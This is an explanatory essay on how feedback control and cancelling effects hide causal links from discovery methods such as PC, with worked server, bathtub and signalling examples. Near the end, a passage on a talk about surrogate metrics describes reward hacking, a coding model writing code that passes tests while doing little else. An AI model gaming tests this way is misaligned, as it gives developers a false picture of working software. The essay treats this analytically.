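Stein and colleagues built cancellation into TCD-Arena, a testing kit that measures how discovery methods for time series cope as their assumptions fail by degrees. It plants a triangle in a simulated system and sets its coefficients as follows:

Xₖ = 2v·Xⱼ + noise

Xᵢ = (d − v)·Xⱼ + 0.5·Xₖ + noise

The value of v is random, between 0.3 and 0.5. The indirect route contributes 0.5 × 2v = v, so the total effect of Xⱼ on Xᵢ is d. The benchmark lowers d from 0.2 to 0 in steps of 0.05. It has one version where all three variables belong to the same time step, and another where Xⱼ acts on Xₖ one step later and on Xᵢ two steps later. A separate test weakens all the effects in the system until the coefficients lie between 0.03 and 0.05, instead of balancing them.

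The simulated systems have five or seven variables and run for 250 or 1,000 time steps. For every combination of settings, the researchers generated 100 random systems and ran ten methods on each. They scored each resulting graph by dividing its number of wrong edges by the number of true edges, so lower scores are better and an empty graph scores 1. The following scores are for delayed effects, averaged over the benchmark's 33 assumption failures, including cancellation.

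| Method | Approach | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| VarLiNGAM | LiNGAM for time series | 0.408 |
| GVAR | Granger-style regression | 0.424 |
| Dynotears | optimizes a linear graph | 0.445 |
| NTS-NOTears | optimizes a nonlinear graph | 0.445 |
| F-PCMCI | PCMCI with variable filtering | 0.499 |
| SVAR-RFCI | FCI for time series | 0.517 |
| CausalPretraining | pretrained neural network | 0.530 |
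| PCMCI+ | independence tests | 0.539 |
| Cross-correlation | baseline | 0.582 |
| PCMCI | independence tests | 0.601 |

Methods that estimate all the coefficients together did better overall than those that use independence tests to decide on each edge separately, and PCMCI scored worse than the simple baseline. For effects within a single time step, Dynotears had the lowest error, at 0.515, while VarLiNGAM's was 0.692.

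These averages are weak evidence about cancellation because noisy measurements, missing data and hidden causes account for much of them. Stein and colleagues point out on their conference poster that the ranking of methods depends on the specific violation.

Several of these methods should be able to handle the delayed version of the triangle. When d is 0, the direct effect is still between −0.5 and −0.3, which a Granger-style regression can estimate. Unlike PC, PCMCI has a second stage that can condition on Xₖ and detect the direct effect even if the first stage missed it. The version within one time step is harder.

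### Effects that change sign

In the triangle, the effects along the two routes cancel at every moment. A single arrow's effect can also cancel out over time if it is positive at some times and negative at others. *When Dependence Disappears* (2026) argues that this is a common and neglected source of unfaithfulness in nonlinear systems, and that it does not require finely tuned coefficients.

The paper considers a system Yₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, Sₜ), where S is a hidden state. The effect of X on Y is the slope of f with respect to X, which can be positive in some states and negative in others. A log without S shows only the average slope, weighted by how much time the system spends in each state. If positive and negative slopes get similar weight, they mostly cancel. In a linear system the slope is the same in every state, so an average of zero would mean no effect. The paper's example is a predator-prey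 system, where the effect of predators on prey growth changes sign between collapse and recovery.

A model server could behave the same way. When traffic is light, a larger batch size may raise latency because early requests wait for the batch to fill. When traffic is heavy, it may lower latency by clearing the queue faster. Suppose each extra unit of batch size adds 0.5 to latency in light traffic and subtracts 0.5 in heavy traffic, and batch size and noise each have unit variance. If the server spends equal time in both states, and batch size doesn't depend on the state, the correlation between batch size and latency is zero. If it spends 55% of the time in one state and 45% in the other, the correlation is about 0.045, the same as in the nearly balanced triangle.

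The example shows that the argument still needs a balance, but between the times spent in each phase instead of between coefficients. A server that spent 80% of its time under light traffic would have an average effect of 0.3, which is easy to find. According to the paper, oscillation and feedback routinely produce roughly balanced weights, though exact cancellation is rare. Rough balance is plausible for systems that swing regularly between two phases, but the paper supports the claim with theory and a toy example and doesn't measure how often real systems come close to balance.

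Batch size and latency are also still dependent here, even though their correlation is zero. On the server that divides its time equally, latency varies more when the batch is unusually large or small, because such a batch moves latency away from its average in one direction or the other. The squares of the two variables have a correlation of 0.2. A test for nonlinear dependence could find this connection with a moderately long log, but PC with partial correlations would miss it. If the log records traffic, an engineer can also analyze busy and quiet periods separately and find the full effect in each.

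A hidden state is harder to deal with. Unfolding the graph over time helps when the opposing effects occur at different delays, but according to *When Dependence Disappears*, it can't undo averaging over unrecorded states. The paper suggests convergent cross mapping instead of a direct test for dependence between X and Y. This method describes each moment by several successive values of Y, finds other moments when Y had a similar recent history, and checks whether X was similar at those moments too. If it was, Y contains information about X, which suggests that the two are causally connected.

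## How a feedback loop removes correlations from a log

A feedback controller hides the effect of load on latency because it keeps changing its output until latency returns to its target. Nobody has to set its coefficients so that two effects cancel, as someone must for a router to hide the effect of prompt length on latency. The model server with a capacity controller is simple enough to work through by hand.

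### The controlled server in numbers

Suppose the controller acts once per time step and corrects for the whole error it has just measured:

P(t) = O(t) + D(t)

O(t+1) = O(t) − P(t)

P is the deviation of latency from its target, D is the effect of the load on latency, and O is the controller's correction. If D suddenly rises by 100 milliseconds and stays there, latency is 100 milliseconds too high for one step. The controller then lowers O by 100 milliseconds, and latency is back on target from the next step onward.

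Substituting the first equation into the second gives O(t+1) = O(t) − O(t) − D(t) = −D(t). It follows that

O(t) = −D(t−1)

P(t) = D(t) − D(t−1)

The correction always fits the load of the previous step, and the only thing left in latency is the change in load since then.

Load usually changes little from one step to the next. Let D have a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.99 between successive steps and a correlation of 0.99ⁿ between steps n apart. Then:

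Var(P) = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02

Cov(P, D) = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01

Cov(P, O) = −0.99 + 1 = 0.01

The standard deviation of P is √0.02, or about 0.14. If load typically changes latency by 100 milliseconds, latency varies by only about 14 milliseconds. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two variables' standard deviations gives their correlation.

| Pair | Correlation in the log | Direct arrow in the true graph |
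|---|---|---|
| P and D | 0.07 | yes, from D to P |
| P and O | 0.07 | yes, in both directions |
| O and D | −0.99 | no |

### What PC does with this log

*A Fast PC Algorithm with Reversed-order Pruning and A Parallelization Strategy* gives the usual rule for deleting an edge.

 In that 2021 paper, PC deletes the edge between two variables if their sample correlation r satisfies

|arctanh(r)| ≤ 1.96 / √(N − |K| − 3)

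where N is the number of rows, |K| is the number of variables in the conditioning set and 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level. In the first round K is empty, so a log of 200 rows has a cutoff of about 0.14. This is twice the true correlation between P and either of the other variables.

If the 200 rows are far enough apart to be independent, PC deletes the P–D edge about 83% of the time and the P–O edge equally often. It deletes both about two thirds of the time, leaving only an edge between O and D, which have no direct connection. Kennaway illustrates how this can mislead people with the example of a candle near a thermostat. The thermostat senses only its own temperature, but because the furnace's output is lower when the candle is present, someone might look for the mechanism by which the furnace detects candles.

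The log does contain evidence of the connection between P and D. Their partial correlation given O is:

(0.0707 + 0.0707 × 0.99) / √((1 − 0.0707²)(1 − 0.99²)) = 0.141 / 0.141 = 1

This test would also reduce the effective sample size very little. According to *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, each variable in the conditioning set lowers it by one, so conditioning on O is like losing one row in 200. But PC has usually deleted the edge P–D before it reaches this test.

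An ordinary regression does not have this problem. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* points out that if control is imperfect, regressing indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and cooling gives their true effects, which are equal and opposite. On the server, regressing P on O and D gives a coefficient of 1 for each.

With about 1,600 independent rows, PC would detect the correlation of 0.07 between P and D 80% of the time. If PC keeps the edges P–O and P–D, it also keeps the false edge O–D, because O and D have a partial correlation of −1 given P. The three edges then form a complete triangle, and PC cannot determine the direction of any of them.

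### Kennaway's simulations

Kennaway simulated an integral controller, dO/dt = k(R − P), where the controlled variable P is the sum of the controller's output O and a disturbance D. In his first example, the set point R stays at zero and the gain k is 100, so the loop settles in about 0.01 seconds. The disturbance is random but smooth, with a standard deviation of 1, and values at least a second apart are unrelated. The simulation runs for 1,000 seconds in steps of 0.001 seconds, which gives a million rows.

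His second example also varies the set point, in the same way as the disturbance but independently of it. E is the error, R − P. The third example holds the set point at zero again and splits the disturbance into a part the experimenter can measure, D₀, and an unmeasured part, D₁, which accounts for a tenth of the variance.

| Example | Pair | Correlation | Direct arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Constant set point | D and P | 0.043 | yes |
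| | P and O | 0.002 | yes |
| | D and O | −0.999 | no |
| 2. Varying set point | D and P | −0.031 | yes |
| | E and O | −0.002 | yes |
| | O and P | 0.718 | yes |
| | R and P | 0.998 | no |
| | R and O | 0.717 | no |
| | D and O | −0.718 | no |
| 3. Unmeasured disturbance | D₀ and P | 0.042 | yes |
| | D₀ and O | −0.947 | no |

Neighboring rows are nearly identical, so a million rows contain less information than a million independent rows would. Kennaway generated pairs of unrelated smooth series of the same length and found that their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.023, which is what about 1,900 independent rows would give. He therefore treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. Sampling the same 1,000 seconds more frequently would not lower that cutoff.

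In the second example, the controller keeps P almost equal to R, so O must be close to R − D. Since R and D are independent and have equal variance, O has a correlation of about 0.71 (1/√2) with R and −0.71 with D. O has no correlation with the error, even though the controller sets O using only the error.

The third example is closest to a real server log. P equals O + D exactly, but O + D₀, which omits the unmeasured part of the disturbance, has a correlation of only 0.132 with P. The unmeasured part has a standard deviation of 0.318, about seven times that of P (0.046). Leaving it out also weakens the evidence that PC overlooks. The partial correlation between D₀ and P given O, calculated from Kennaway's correlations, is about 0.14, but it would be 1 if the log included the whole disturbance.

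### Why a variable is uncorrelated with its own rate of change

The near-zero correlation between O and P follows from a theorem that Kennaway proves, which also explains the capacitor. Let x be a quantity that varies smoothly and has the same value at the start and end of an interval. Its rate of change, ẋ, then averages zero over the interval, and

∫ x ẋ dt = ½ (x(end)² − x(start)²) = 0

The covariance of x and ẋ is therefore zero, and so is their correlation. Intuitively, x rises through each level as often as it falls through it, and the contributions of these crossings to the integral cancel.

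A second version drops the condition on the endpoints and applies over unlimited time. The correlation between x and ẋ is then zero whenever it exists and both have long-run averages. The requirement of long-run averages excludes eᵗ, which equals its own rate of change but grows without limit.

Under integral control with a set point of zero, dO/dt = −kP, so P is proportional to the rate of change of O. P and O must therefore be uncorrelated for any smooth disturbance and any gain that keeps the loop stable.

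A controller that acts in steps leaves a small correlation. In the server example, P has a correlation of 0.07 with the correction before each adjustment, −0.07 with the correction after it, and zero with the average of the two. In general, if the controller removes a fraction g of the error at each step, the correlation between P and O is g/2 times the ratio of their standard deviations. Kennaway's gain of 100 and step of 0.001 seconds make g = 0.1, so the correlation is 0.05 × 0.043 = 0.002, the value in his table.

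A reader of Kennaway's earlier essay, *Causality does not imply correlation*, objected that the example confuses a whole waveform with its value at one moment. The voltage at one instant does not determine the current at that instant, because the current also depends on the voltage just before. The full history of the voltage does determine the current, and the two histories are perfectly related.

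The objection is correct. On the server, P(t) = O(t) − O(t+1), so a table with two successive values of O in each row reveals the relation exactly, as long as the rows are as close together as the controller's steps. The essay adds that even a detailed record would not show whether the voltage causes the current or the other way around, because some power supplies set the current instead.

### Proportional control and fast disturbances

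In the fourth example, the controller is proportional and the integration happens in the environment:

O = k(R − P)

P = D_P + ∫ (O + D_O) dt

A request queue works similarly, because its length accumulates the difference between arrivals and completed requests. D_O disturbs the queue's growth rate, and D_P shifts its length directly.

P has a correlation of 0.997 with the set point, but only 0.008 and 0.001 with the two disturbances. The error has a correlation of −0.527 with D_O, so the log retains some evidence of that disturbance. D_P is uncorrelated with every other variable. To keep P near the set point, O has to offset the rate of change of D_P, and by the theorem this rate is uncorrelated with D_P itself. Proportional control therefore leaves a clear correlation between disturbance and error when P responds immediately, as in P = O + D, but may not when the environment accumulates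 its inputs.

The fifth example repeats the others with a gain of 1 and with disturbances that change within a tenth of a second. At this gain the loop takes about a second to settle, so the controller is too slow to counteract the disturbances. In the first system, P is almost equal to D, and the two are correlated again. But O is still proportional to the integral of P, so O and P remain uncorrelated. In the second and third systems, O is uncorrelated with every other variable.

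Kennaway concludes that no method can find the connections of such a variable from observational data. That conclusion is too strong if the log contains the whole disturbance, because P − D then equals O exactly. It holds for PC, which deletes all the variable's edges in the first round.

### Longer and coarser logs

A longer log can detect a weak correlation, although Kennaway is right that longer runs would not reveal stronger ones. In his first example, P and O are uncorrelated and D = P − O, so the covariance of P and D equals the variance of P. The correlation between P and D is therefore the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. Kennaway reports that D varies 23.2 times as much as P, which gives a small but nonzero correlation of 1/23.2, or about 0.043.

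With about 4,200 independent rows, PC would detect this correlation 80% of the time. It would still delete the edge between P and O, whose correlation is zero in continuous time, leaving P–D and D–O. Because PC separated P and O without conditioning on any variable, it would treat D as a collider and return P → D ← O. In this graph, latency and the controller's correction both affect the load. PC would restore one of the two real connections it missed in the short log, but with the arrow reversed.

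A coarser log makes the correlations even weaker. If the server log stores averages over 60 steps, the errors within each interval add up to the difference between the load at its end and the load just before it began. The correlation between average latency and average load falls from 0.07 to 0.009. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) proves a general version of this for integral control. In the long-run average, a measured signal under such control equals its set point, so the information about the disturbances is in the controller's output and not in the signal.

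Some advice for studying systems with feedback therefore backfires here. Kennaway cites Lacerda and colleagues, who developed a discovery method for graphs with cycles and recommend sampling at intervals longer than any temporary response. A log sampled that slowly no longer shows how the controller reacts.

Kennaway also delayed the effect of O, as would happen if new machines needed time to start. The correlations hardly changed as long as the loop remained stable, even when he compared values from different times.

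An algorithm designed for cyclic graphs can fail in the same way. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that Richardson's 1996 algorithm for these graphs also assumes faithfulness.

### How feedback differs from path cancellation

If we unfold the server's graph over time, the weak correlation between P and D can look like another case of path cancellation. The direct arrow from present load to present latency contributes 1 to their covariance. The controller's response to the previous load, which was almost equal to the present load, contributes −0.99.

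With a feedback controller, nobody has to tune the second coefficient to match the first. Suppose a software update doubles the effect of load on latency, so that P = O + 2D. The controller then settles on O(t) = −2D(t−1), and the correlation between P and D is still 0.07. In the router example, changing a single coefficient brought the correlation back.

The measure-zero defense of faithfulness therefore does not apply, because a feedback loop produces near-zero correlations across a range of gains and effect sizes. Weinberger reaches the same conclusion about the Watt governor and describes such cases as failures of transitivity, in which each variable affects the next but the first has no lasting effect on the last. He also argues that they cause little harm if analysts match each model to the right timescale.

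Weinberger considers failures of transitivity less worrying than a balanced triangle because an analyst can detect them from the data. An analyst could not detect the failure in Kennaway's first example this way, because the only independence is between P and O, which is exactly what the wrong graph P → D ← O implies. More generally, Kennaway says that the data from each of his systems are faithful to some causal graph, but never to the real one. His second example also violates a weaker form of faithfulness.

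Benchmarks that test only path cancellation provide little evidence about this problem. Stein and colleagues plan to add other kinds of unfaithfulness to TCD-Arena, including deterministic relations and effects that depend on a combination of variables, but they do not list feedback controllers.

### Better control leaves less evidence

W. Ross Ashby described this property of good controllers in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), decades before causal discovery algorithms existed. He imagines choosing between two water baths by exposing both to similar disturbances for a day and comparing their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record contains no information about the disturbances. In general, Ashby writes, a good regulator "blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to essential variables".

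On the server, control improves when the load changes more slowly, because the correction for the previous step is closer to what the current step needs. The table shows how this affects detection of the correlation between P and D. The fourth column gives the number of independent rows needed to detect it 80% of the time with a test at the 5% level. The last column assumes that the logged load contains random error with a tenth of the load's variance.

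| Correlation of load between steps | Standard deviation of P | Correlation of P and D | Rows needed | Partial correlation of P and D given O, with noisy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 155 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1,600 | 0.41 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 16,000 | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 160,000 | 0.04 |

If the log recorded load exactly, the last column would be 1 in every row. Conditioning on the controller's output is therefore a good remedy only if the error in the load column is small compared with the variation left in latency, which is tiny under good control.

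Errors in the latency column have a similar effect. If load makes latency vary by 100 milliseconds and control reduces this to 14, a random recording error of 30 milliseconds lowers the correlation between P and D from 0.07 to 0.03. The same error would hardly matter on a server without a controller.

Control can also worsen because the controller reacts too weakly. Suppose it removes only a fraction of the error at each step, while the load's correlation between steps stays at 0.99.

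| Fraction removed per step | Standard deviation of P | P and D | P and O | O and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.005 | −0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.002 | −0.30 |

As control weakens, the correlation between load and latency returns, but the correlation between latency and the controller's output gets even closer to zero. In the last three rows of the table, 200 independent log entries are usually enough for PC to return P → D ← O. PC therefore returns the same backwards graph for a mediocre controller as it does for a good controller with a very long log.

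Even a correlation that remains in the log can be misleading. Desai and colleagues give an example of two variables in a feedback loop, where the first raises the second, the second lowers the first, and independent noise disturbs both. Holding the first variable one unit higher raises the second by one unit. But regressing the second on the first, using data from normal operation, gives a slope of −0.125, which has the wrong sign.

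## What a graph learned at equilibrium means

A graph learned from a well-controlled system usually misdescribes the mechanism, but it may still correctly show what a lasting change does once the system has settled. The standard example is a bathtub with the water running, which Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon analyzed in 1994.

### A bathtub that adapts

Water enters the tub from a faucet at a constant rate and leaves through a drain. Deeper water raises the pressure at the drain, and both a higher pressure and a larger drain speed up the outflow. Blom and Mooij describe the tub with three equations, where a to e are positive constants:

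rate of change of depth = a × (inflow − outflow)

rate of change of pressure = b × (c × depth − pressure)

rate of change of outflow = d × (e × drain size × pressure − outflow)

In the simulation, the inflow is 5, the drain size is 1.2, c is 1.2 and e is 0.8. The tub settles at an outflow of 5, a pressure of 5.2 and a depth of 4.3. Enlarging the drain to 1.3 raises the outflow above 5 at first. The water level then falls, and the lower pressure slows the outflow. The tub settles at a depth of 4.0 and a pressure of 4.8, and the outflow adapts perfectly, returning to exactly 5.

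The first equation has the same form as an integral controller. Depth acts as the controller's output, the inflow as the set point, the outflow as the controlled variable and the drain size as a disturbance.

Perfect adaptation is common in biology. In a model of viral infection that Blom and Mooij discuss, the number of infected cells returns to its old level after the body starts producing more of the cells that the virus attacks, because the immune response keeps growing until the number is back at that level. They also cite Ma and colleagues' exhaustive search of three-node biochemical networks, which found two main designs that adapt robustly. One uses negative feedback. In the other, the input affects the output along two opposing routes, which don't need to be tuned because the output depends only on the ratio of two intermediate concentrations, and that ratio stays the same when the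 input changes.

### Causal ordering step by step

At equilibrium every rate of change is zero, which leaves four equations:

1. inflow = the rate set at the faucet
2. inflow = outflow
3. pressure = c × depth
4. outflow = e × drain size × pressure

Simon's 1953 causal ordering algorithm finds the order in which such equations can be solved. At each step it solves the smallest group of equations with as many unknowns as equations, then draws an arrow to each newly solved variable from every known variable in the group. The drain size counts as known from the start because it comes from outside the system.

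Equation 1 has one unknown and gives the inflow. Equation 2 then gives the outflow, so the algorithm draws an arrow from inflow to outflow. Equation 3 still has two unknowns, but equation 4 has only one, the pressure, which gets arrows from outflow and drain size. Equation 3 now gives the depth, with an arrow from pressure. The result is:

inflow → outflow → pressure → depth, with drain size → pressure

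At equilibrium, no path leads from the drain size to the outflow. Before equilibrium there is one, because the three rates of change depend on each other and have to be solved together. Blom and Mooij prove that a variable adapts perfectly if a path reaches it before equilibrium but not at equilibrium, assuming that a path before equilibrium produces at least a temporary response. An engineer who knows a system's equations can therefore find perfect adaptation without simulating the system.

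The algorithm can't determine causes from the equations alone. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) gives the example of a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading. The equation "temperature = reading" is the same in both directions, so the algorithm can identify the temperature as the cause only if it is given the information that the temperature is determined outside the model.

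The result can also depend on how we write the equations. In a basic enzyme reaction, the amount of product adapts perfectly to one of the reaction rates, but the original equations leave a path between that rate and the product. The path disappears if we replace one equation with the sum of two others.

### Independences and interventions come apart

Blom and colleagues prove that the independences implied by the bathtub graph hold in equilibrium data, provided that each step of the ordering has a unique solution and the outside influences are mutually independent. For example, inflow and depth are independent given outflow. Denver Dash simulated bathtubs until they settled and ran PC on the results. Blom and Mooij note that he obtained the same graph. PC's tests were therefore accurate, and the graph was faithful to the data.

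The arrows in a graph learned at equilibrium can still mislead anyone planning an intervention. Suppose rain adds 1 unit of water to the 5 entering the tub from the faucet. The outflow must then rise to 6 to restore equilibrium, which requires a pressure of 6.3 and a depth of 5.2. An analyst reading the graph would expect only the depth to change, because rain directly affects how fast the depth changes and no arrow leaves depth.

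The analyst goes wrong by assuming that the equation for a variable's rate of change also determines that variable at equilibrium. Equation 2 comes from the rate of change of depth, but at equilibrium it determines the outflow. Rain alters equation 2, so it affects the outflow and everything after it in the graph. Equation 3 describes how pressure responds to depth, but at equilibrium it determines the depth. On the moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, the pressure would settle at the same value and the water would be six times as deep, if the tub were tall enough.

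Blom and colleagues therefore use two graphs. The Markov ordering graph contains only variables and represents the independences. The causal ordering graph also records which equation determines which variable, so it can predict the effects of rain or weaker gravity. A discovery algorithm working from equilibrium data can learn only the Markov ordering graph.

Even an instruction such as "set the depth to 5" is ambiguous. If someone holds the depth at 5 by adding or removing water, the pressure becomes 6 and the outflow 5.8, although the learned graph has no path from depth to outflow. The graph would be right only for an experiment that set the depth and also cut its connection to the pressure.

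The same method gives the equilibrium graph of the controlled server. At equilibrium P = R, so the set point determines latency, and P = O + D then determines the correction O:

R → P → O ← D

This graph correctly predicts that a lasting rise in load will change the correction but not the latency. It also fits Kennaway's simulation with a varying set point, where the disturbance was strongly correlated with the output but not with the controlled variable. The arrow from D to O represents the total effect on O of a lasting change in D, not a direct connection.

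### A reversed arrow in a signaling pathway

RAS, RAF, MEK and ERK are proteins that relay signals inside cells. Each activates the next, and in Blom and Mooij's model ERK also inhibits RAS, which closes a feedback loop. They assume that the reactions that activate and deactivate ERK are saturated, which gives:

rate of change of ERK = k × MEK − constant

ERK therefore acts as an integral controller for MEK. MEK returns to the constant divided by k, however strong the outside stimulus that activates RAS. Across 500 simulated equilibria, the stimulus had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with RAS, the first protein it acts on, but 0.78 with ERK, the last.

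Now suppose that a drug weakens MEK's effect on ERK, which lowers k. MEK must settle at a higher level to compensate. Let C be the strength of the drug's effect. The causal ordering algorithm uses ERK's equation to determine MEK, MEK's to determine RAF, RAF's to determine RAS and RAS's to determine ERK:

C → MEK → RAF → RAS → ERK

C and MEK are dependent, MEK and RAF are dependent, and C and RAF are independent given MEK. In Local Causal Discovery, the three-variable test described earlier, this pattern counts as evidence that MEK causes RAF. Blom and Mooij ran the test on 500 simulated equilibria and found all six patterns that the equilibrium graph predicts, and no others. Three of these (MEK to RAF, MEK to RAS and RAF to RAS) reverse the order in which the proteins activate each other, while the other three end at ERK and agree with that order.

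The reversed arrows correctly show the effects of lasting changes. In the model, weakening MEK's effect on ERK raises RAF because less inhibition reaches RAS. But it would be wrong to infer from the arrows that RAF does not activate MEK.

Blom and Mooij also examined a well-known dataset from Sachs and colleagues (2005), who measured proteins in individual cells under 14 conditions and published the graph RAF → MEK → ERK. According to that graph, a drug that inhibits MEK's activity should affect only ERK, but active RAF and MEK rose sharply in the data. Blom and Mooij's model predicts four of the five observations they list, and the published graph predicts two. Both models wrongly predict that MEK and ERK are dependent within each condition.

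This is weak evidence for perfect adaptation, because imperfect feedback from ERK would also raise RAF and MEK. Blom and Mooij don't claim that their model is realistic, and they point out that a model with so many parameters can fit a lot of data. Neither model explains why another drug greatly reduced MEK but left RAF and ERK almost unchanged.

Local Causal Discovery found no complete pattern in the real data at the 1% significance level. RAF still depended on the drug given MEK (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸), although the evidence for this was much weaker than the evidence that MEK depended on the drug given RAF (p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁶⁸). Nearly perfect adaptation would produce this difference, but Blom and Mooij caution against drawing conclusions from it.

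### Does homeostasis harm causal inference?

Homeostasis is the way organisms keep quantities such as body temperature steady, and philosophers often extend the term to machines. Weinberger argues that violations of faithfulness caused by homeostasis need not harm causal inference. His main example is the Watt governor.

The steam engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve. In the short run, speed affects the angle of the arms, the angle affects the steam supply, and that supply and the workload determine whether the engine speeds up or slows down.

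The engine runs at a steady speed only if the force from the steam balances the workload. The workload therefore determines the steam supply, the steam supply determines the angle of the arms, and the arms stay at that angle at only one speed. The equilibrium graph is workload → steam → angle → speed, so the arrow between angle and speed has reversed.

Weinberger holds that each graph is right at its own timescale. Faithfulness fails only if an analyst keeps using the short-run graph after the engine has settled, when the equilibrium graph should replace it. Weinberger (2025) makes the same point about the bathtub in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*. A larger drain can change the outflow one minute later but not ten minutes later. These two results are consistent because the outflows at those times are different variables.

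He even argues that causal inference depends on such violations. If every brief disturbance had lasting effects, almost everything in a complex system would depend on everything else, and no simple graph could describe its long-run behavior.

Dash objected that equilibrium graphs fail under some interventions, as the bathtub graph does when someone holds the depth fixed. He and Marek Druzdzel proposed that a causal graph is adequate only if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on all its variables. Weinberger rejects this requirement. In his view, an equilibrium graph applies only while the feedback loop is intact, so it covers changes to the faucet or the drain but not interventions that fix the depth, pressure or outflow.

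An experimenter needs the short-run model to know which variables belong to the loop. Dash worries that someone with only equilibrium data cannot know when the graph will fail. Weinberger acknowledges this worry but sets the case aside because he starts from the short-run model. An engineer with only a log often has just equilibrium data, so Dash's worry still matters in that case.

Kennaway concludes the opposite, that no method requiring faithfulness applies to control systems. He dismisses the bathtub as a counterexample because it settles passively, while a control system leaves little or no steady-state error. This difference matters less than he suggests, because the bathtub's outflow returns exactly to its old value after a change in the drain, for the same mathematical reason that a controlled variable does under integral control.

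Kennaway's argument about timing is more serious. Dash recommended studying a system before it reaches equilibrium, but in Kennaway's simulation with disturbances ten times faster than the controller, the controller's output was still uncorrelated with the variable it controlled. Disturbances of intermediate speed produce a mixture of the short-run and long-run patterns. Kennaway expects the correlations to be even more confusing when one controller adjusts the set point of another, faster one.

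PC's results on the controlled server partly support both Weinberger and Kennaway. From a short log, PC usually keeps only the edge between load and the controller's correction. This is the correct skeleton for the equilibrium graph with a constant set point, as Weinberger's account predicts. But from a longer log of Kennaway's first example, PC would return the graph P → D ← O, which is wrong at every timescale.

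Kennaway's examples show that tests based on faithfulness can miss the mechanism even with a lot of data. His evidence is theoretical and simulated, and he leaves open how much the problem affects real datasets. Weinberger shows that a graph can misdescribe the mechanism and still predict the effects of lasting changes. But an analyst can't tell from PC's output alone whether the graph is short-run, long-run or a mixture that is neither.

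### Matching instead of holding steady

Weinberger also points out in his 2025 paper that the engine's equilibrium speed falls slightly as the workload rises, varying inversely with the square root of the workload, although the governor is usually described as holding the speed constant. The angle of the arms both measures the speed and sets the steam valve, so the governor can supply more steam for a heavier load only if the engine runs slower.

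The governor is a proportional controller, so it cannot hold speed exactly at a set point. A lasting change in workload therefore leaves some change in speed, and a log that covers many different workloads could reveal the connection between the two.

According to Weinberger, the governor makes the steam supply match the workload. This relationship is the first arrow in the equilibrium graph and is easy to overlook in the short-run equations. He argues that such matching relationships show where to intervene. For example, widening a busy highway often fails to reduce congestion because the extra space attracts more drivers until the road is full again. Urban planners therefore prefer measures that reduce demand, such as congestion pricing.

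A 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, applied this idea to the evaluation of AI systems. Surrogate metrics are what developers measure in place of something they care about more. For example, developers who want working software might train a coding model to pass as many tests as possible. Among ordinary programs, the share of tests passed correlates with how well the software works, but under heavy training the model may learn to write code that passes the tests and does little else. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the intended task.

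According to the talk's abstract, a correlation between surrogate and target does not show that improving the surrogate will keep improving the target. It recommends that developers check whether each further gain in the surrogate still comes with a gain in the target, and stop optimizing when it doesn't. In the example, they would regularly have people use the software and compare the results with the test scores. This advice is sound because optimization is an intervention, and the original correlation comes from data recorded before it.

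The abstract reports no experiment. The comparison with the governor is also limited, because an engine can run at a steady speed only if the steam matches the load, while test scores can keep rising after the software has stopped improving. Developers have to measure the target themselves to know whether the software is still improving.

### Naming the timescale

A causal explanation of a controlled system should state how long after a change it applies and whether the controller was running. The table shows why, using the example of a server whose integral controller can always add or remove machines. Effects are in milliseconds.

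| Lasting change | Latency before the controller reacts | Latency after it settles | Controller's correction after it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load adds 100 to latency | +100 | 0 | −100 |
| An operator adds machines by hand, which removes 100 | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| An operator raises the latency target by 100 | 0 | +100 | +100 |

An engineer who says that load does not affect latency is right about the third column and wrong about the second.

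## Controllers in AI serving, training and steering

A service that runs on many servers needs a dispatcher to assign each new job to a server. A popular rule is to pick the server with the shortest queue. If one server slows down, its queue grows, the dispatcher sends it fewer jobs, and the queue shrinks back to the length of the others. Xu and Mendelson (2024) call this "adaptive information erasure" in *Detecting Service Slowdown using Observational Data*, because the dispatcher's reaction removes the evidence of the slowdown from the queue lengths.

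Here P is the difference between one server's queue and the average queue, and its set point R is zero. D is the server's loss of speed, and O is the share of new jobs that the dispatcher sends to that server.

### How a dispatcher hides a slow server

Suppose ten servers run close to full capacity and one drops to half speed. Every server is busy almost all the time, so the slow server completes half as many jobs as a healthy one. Its queue is stable only if it also receives half as many. The dispatcher therefore ends up sending it about 5.3% of jobs and each of the others about 10.5%, while all ten queues stay about equally long.

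Xu and Mendelson prove that a common way of using queue lengths to identify a slow server fails when the load is high enough. They assume the operator knows that exactly one server has slowed down, and by how much. The operator gives each server a score that depends only on its own queue lengths, such as their average, and names a server if its score exceeds every other score by a fixed percentage. For any slowdown, percentage and number of rows, the chance of naming the right server approaches zero as the load approaches capacity.

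The proof relies on the fact that when a dispatcher balances queues well, all the queues get longer as the load rises, but the differences between them stay small in comparison. The ratio between any two scores approaches 1, so no server's score differs from the others by the required percentage.

The theorem does not cover rules that compare the servers within each row, and the remedy is such a rule. For each row, the operator works out which server would have received a job arriving at that moment, which Xu and Mendelson call the potential action. A slow server rarely has the shortest queue, so it gets few potential actions. Near full capacity, the ratio of its count to a healthy server's count approaches the ratio of their speeds, so the counts also measure how bad the slowdown is.

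The dispatcher removes the information from each server's column taken alone, but the log as a whole still contains it, because the operator computes potential actions from the same queue lengths as before.

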